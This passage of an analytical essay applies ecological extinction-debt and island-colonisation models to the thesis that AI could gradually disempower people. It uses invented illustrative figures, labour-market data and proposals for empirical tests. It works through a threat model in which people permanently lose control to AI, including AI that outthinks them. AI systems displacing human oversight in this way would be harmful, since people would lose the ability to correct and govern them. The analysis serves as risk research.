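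A more hopeful reply to Kulveit and his co-authors compares people to the aristocracy during the industrial revolution. Aristocrats lost power as a class, but the economy was growing, so individual aristocrats did not necessarily become worse off. People might similarly live on property and investments, as pensioners do now, while AIs ran most of the economy. The law would protect people, as it now protects individuals from a society that could easily overpower them. On this view, relative disempowerment need never become absolute, and it might even be good if AIs have interests that deserve respect.

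The aristocrats' history is only partly reassuring, because the industrialists who overtook them still needed human workers and governments still needed human taxpayers and soldiers, so the law continued to serve people of some kind. In the imaginary state, people's property rights would depend on a government that no longer needs them. If the government raised taxes on their investments or let AI companies buy up farmland, they would have to rely on their votes to stop it.

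## Does the ecological mechanism carry over to people and AI?

In a hypothetical state funded by AI profits, people keep their votes and property after the government stops needing them. This resembles an extinction debt, but the cause may be different. A plant species with an extinction debt dies out because too few seedlings replace the adults that die. The analogy explains this case only if people lose influence in a similar way, with too few newcomers replacing those who leave influential roles.

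The parts of the two processes match up roughly as follows.

| In the 1994 model | For people and AI | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Habitat sites | Roles that need people, in firms, governments and armies | Some roles carry far more influence than others, and societies invent new ones |
| Destroyed sites | Roles closed to people because AI does the work better or more cheaply | A new law can reopen a role |
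| Recruitment | People entering the roles that remain | Many entrants come from schools, not from people already in the roles |
| Surviving individuals | Incumbents, and formal rights such as the vote | Incumbents retire, but a right has no natural lifespan |
| Extinction | The end of human influence | People are still alive, and influence has no obvious zero |

The analogy is weakest for rights. The plant declines slowly partly because each adult lives for decades, and an official who keeps a post until retirement is similar. But each new generation of citizens gets the vote automatically on coming of age, so the right to vote could outlast the government's need for voters by centuries. A parliament could also abolish that right in a day. So nobody could estimate a half-life for rights from how long people live or work.

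### Is AI the habitat loss or the competitor?

The table treats the roles that AI takes as destroyed habitat. Destroyed habitat is empty, though, and AI occupies these roles, so it may be more natural to think of AI as a better competitor. Stevens's textbook chapter, *Coexistence via competition, dispersal, and storage*, gives the condition for a weaker species to survive alongside a stronger one in an intact habitat. If both have the death rate m, the weaker species needs

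c₂/c₁ > c₁/m

where c₁ is the stronger species' colonisation rate and c₂ is its own. Suppose AI spreads into roles at a rate of 0.08 and drops out of them at 0.04, which would give it half of all roles. People would then need a rate above 0.16, more than twice AI's.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect AI to spread faster than people. Human experts need years of training, whereas a company can copy an AI system for the cost of the computing. A species that competes worse and also spreads more slowly loses every site, even without habitat destruction. If people are also the weaker competitors, their loss of influence would be ordinary competitive exclusion rather than anything like an extinction debt.

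That conclusion requires AI to outcompete people in every role it reaches. In the habitat version, people can keep an advantage in some roles, such as therapy for patients who insist on a human, but might still lose those roles once enough of the others have closed to them.

### Where do new role-holders come from?

The answer depends on how people get into roles, as two simple models illustrate. In both, p is the share of all roles that people hold, D is the share closed to them, and m is the rate at which people leave. If people gain roles only through other people who already have them, the 1994 equation applies unchanged:

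dp/dt = cp(1 − D − p) − mp

If newcomers arrive from outside at a steady rate s, however many people already hold roles, the equation becomes

dp/dt = s(1 − D − p) − mp

and the share settles at s(1 − D)/(s + m). This is above zero unless every role closes.

Ecologists use the second equation for small islands near a large mainland that keeps supplying colonists. *The mainland-island model*, a short online derivation, concludes that a species on such islands is in theory certain to persist, even if it colonises poorly and often disappears from individual islands.

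The table below compares the two models using invented numbers. People leave roles at 4% a year (m = 0.04), and the entry rates (s = 0.05 and c = 0.09) give both models the same starting point. Roles close at random, and anyone in a role loses it as soon as it closes.

| Roles closed to people | People's share just after the closures | Eventual share, entry from outside | Eventual share, entry only through people in roles |
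|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 56% | 56% |
| 25% | 42% | 42% | 31% |
| 50% | 28% | 28% | 6% |
| 60% | 22% | 22% | 0% |

If newcomers come from outside, closing a quarter of the roles takes away a quarter of what people held, and the decline stops there. If entry depends on the people already in roles, the immediate loss is the same but the decline continues, because fewer role-holders bring in fewer newcomers. Once more than 56% of the roles have closed, the human share eventually falls to zero, but slowly. After 60% of roles close, people still hold about 13% of all roles 30 years later, and 6% after a century.

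The comparison with extinction debt therefore works only if influence depends on existing influence; a delay alone is not enough. If employers close roles by not refilling them, incumbents stay until they choose to leave, and if 4% leave each year, half will be gone after about 17 years. During that time, headcounts would overstate people's position even in the model where nobody is doomed.

Real entry is probably a mixture of the two kinds. *A general model of metapopulation dynamics* (Gotelli and Kelley, 1993) combines them and proves that any colonisation from outside, however small, keeps the occupied share above zero. But the share can still be very small. With a small inflow of outsiders (s = 0.001) added to the model in which people bring in other people, closing 60% of roles leaves people with about 4% of them, and few would consider that influence.

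The outside supply could also shrink. Kulveit and his co-authors expect firms and individuals to invest less in human skills once they think AI will take over the work, even before it does. In the outside-entry model with a quarter of the roles closed, cutting s from 0.05 to 0.01 lowers people's eventual share from 42% to 15%, without closing another role. Schools and training schemes lack the safety that the island equation assumes for the mainland population.

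Entry from outside seems to describe ordinary jobs better, since employers hire strangers all the time. Senior posts, however, usually go to people who have held junior ones. Power over the rules may depend most on existing power. The people who decide whether a judge or a general must be human are mostly legislators and those who can influence them, so people who lose those positions also lose their say over which other positions stay open to humans.

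Researchers should be able to measure which model fits. Gotelli and Kelley looked at three fish species at ten points along the Cimarron River in Oklahoma, and asked whether a species was more likely to colonise empty sites in years when it occupied more of the others. They found no such effect, and the island equation fitted best. Insects on nine mangrove islands did show the effect, though Gotelli and Kelley considered neither data set fully satisfactory. An economist could study occupations in the same way, by testing whether a vacancy is more likely to go to a person, rather than an AI system, where people hold more of the surrounding posts.

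### Feedback in both directions

The 1994 model fixes the amount of destroyed habitat in advance, and the doomed plant's decline does not add to it. People who lose influence, however, may find it harder to defend the roles they still have. Suppose that in the outside-entry model, each percentage point of roles that people lose closes another percentage point. Closing a quarter of the roles then leaves people with 24% of all roles, instead of the 42% they would keep without this feedback. An initial closure of 44% eventually leaves them with none, although newcomers keep trying to enter at the same rate as before. If each point lost closes only half a point more, the initial closure must reach 72% to have that effect. So entry from outside may not prevent people from eventually losing every role if their loss of influence closes enough further roles.

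Unlike plants, people can see a loss coming and resist it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes the risks worse. In them, society drifts towards catastrophe without serious opposition, which he finds implausible given how people have reacted to disruptive technology before. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers have already gone on strike over AI, and Jedlička notes that the workers now at risk are often skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise.

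His "social singularity" is the point at which the expectation of powerful AI provokes a response strong enough to redirect AI's development. Forecasting disempowerment could therefore prevent it. He also doubts that the loss would be global, because the European Union, China and the United States have such different institutions. In the model, such resistance would reopen roles as people's share fell, and if it were strong enough it would outweigh the feedback that closes them.

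History gives more support to the prediction that people will resist than to the hope that they will win. Jedlička himself says that the direct impact of the machine-breakers was often short-lived. He adds that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order, and that people could still permanently lose control to AI that outthinks them. He also imagines opposition from "AI-loyalists", a bloc of people whose livelihoods depend on the AI industry.

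Kulveit and his co-authors also consider opposition. They ask whether people would notice the process and coordinate to stop it, and answer "Not necessarily." One reason is that a remedy in one place can create a weakness in another, as when citizens come to depend on a government that shares out AI profits. Rules protecting human roles also sacrifice some of the value AI could produce, and the more they sacrifice, the harder companies will try to get around them. A country that keeps such rules anyway may fall behind, so the strongest economies could end up in the states where people have the least influence. Kulveit's group therefore regards limits on AI mostly as stopgaps that need international coordination to succeed.

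This makes Jedlička's point about different institutions less reassuring. Their differences make it more likely that some country will protect its people, but also make a common agreement harder to reach, as he acknowledges when discussing AI governance.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about timing, because strikes and uprisings become less effective once AI does the work and the policing. Jedlička thinks events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before a sudden revolt interrupts it. On Kulveit's account, a revolt that late is the most likely to fail, because by then the government could have AI systems that predict unrest and shut it down. Jedlička's objection is therefore strongest if people react early, since resistance, like habitat restoration, may fail if it starts too late.

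### What do the current signs show?

Hiring data from the United States bear some resemblance to a recruitment failure. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports an estimate by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that the country has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its 2005–2019 trend implies, a shortfall of about 4.5%. The researchers found that the shortfall came mostly from employers not hiring, rather than from layoffs. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its recent average in the year to June 2026, while it barely changed in the economy as a whole. If senior staff come from junior posts, hiring fewer beginners now could lead to a shortage of experienced people later.

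AI is only one possible cause. The researchers also mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. The size of the gap also depends on how it is measured. In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, Levanon used the trend from 2015 to 2019 and a somewhat different set of industries, and got a figure twice as large. He argues that the end of the pandemic boom doesn't explain the gap, because employment had almost returned to its old trend by late 2022 and then fell steadily further behind. But any lasting slowdown, whether or not AI caused it, would make the gap widen every year.

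Other evidence points the other way. Since April 2023, while white-collar employment fell by about 700,000, the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. According to Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (2026), the jobs under most threat are a small part of the total. A survey of nearly 1,500 executives and hiring managers, which Kentucky Chamber's *New Report Examines How AI Is Reshaping Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) summarises, found that among employers who had at least explored AI, 46% increased entry-level hiring in 2025 and only 13% reduced it. (Those percentages count employers rather than jobs, so a few large firms making deep cuts could outweigh many small ones making a hire or two.)

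This evidence does not show that people are permanently losing influence. A 4.5% shortfall in one part of the labour market is small compared with the closures that doom anyone in the models, and both models would produce fewer entrants at first. The figures also measure jobs rather than influence, and a country could lose a million office jobs while its government still answered to voters.

*Around 11 million US workers may face AI displacement* (Gonzalez, 2026) also reported that by September 2026 voters around the world had soured on AI because of existential risks and concerns about jobs and energy use. People are therefore reacting while employers and governments still need them, which is when Jedlička's objection is strongest. But this discontent is not yet negative feedback, because it would have to lead to laws or contracts that keep roles open.

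The choice of remedy matters too. Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three US presidents, wants governments to put full employment ahead of cash payments to displaced workers, and to use revenue from AI to create jobs in care, education and public services. Irwin and Brown quote his argument that a tight job market gives workers options. In terms of the analogy, cash keeps people comfortable without giving them the roles that jobs provide. But the government may not need the work done in jobs it creates for people's benefit. If it could easily cut those jobs, the people in them would have little more leverage than people living on cash payments.

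### A test borrowed from ecology

When ecologists suspect an extinction debt, they check whether old maps of a habitat predict today's species better than new maps do. A similar test for people would be to check whether institutions' past dependence on people predicts their current responsiveness to people better than their present dependence does.

Political scientists could test for a similar delay now, without waiting for AI. Kulveit and his co-authors point to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and so rely less on their citizens. A researcher could take many states, including many where oil replaced taxes at different times, and measure how much of each government's revenue came from its people's work and spending 30 years ago and how much does now. The researcher could then check which figure better predicts how responsive the government is today, measured perhaps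 by the share of policy decisions that follow majority opinion. If the older figure predicts it better, some governments would be treating their citizens well out of habit, and that treatment might later get worse.

A lag of decades is plausible. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al.) says that investment in education helped bring democracy to South Korea and Taiwan, but only after two generations. If institutions take that long to become responsive to people, they may take just as long to stop being responsive.

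The test would have the same problems as the original. States that depended heavily on their citizens 30 years ago mostly still do, so it would be hard to separate the effects of past and present dependence. Past dependence might also have left behind courts and parties that can sustain themselves, in which case the extra responsiveness would be permanent and there would be no extinction debt. To rule that out, researchers would have to follow the same states for years and see whether responsiveness fell where it had been higher than expected from present dependence.

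A test for AI would need a different measure of dependence. Kulveit and his co-authors suggest tracking AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, along with the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. Researchers would need to start collecting those figures now, because the test requires earlier data for comparison.

The result could also count against the theory. If present dependence predicted responsiveness best, institutions would be adjusting quickly, and people would see their influence falling while they could still act. If neither past nor present dependence predicted responsiveness, governments' need for their citizens would matter less than Kulveit's group believes, and it would be less dangerous for governments to stop needing them.
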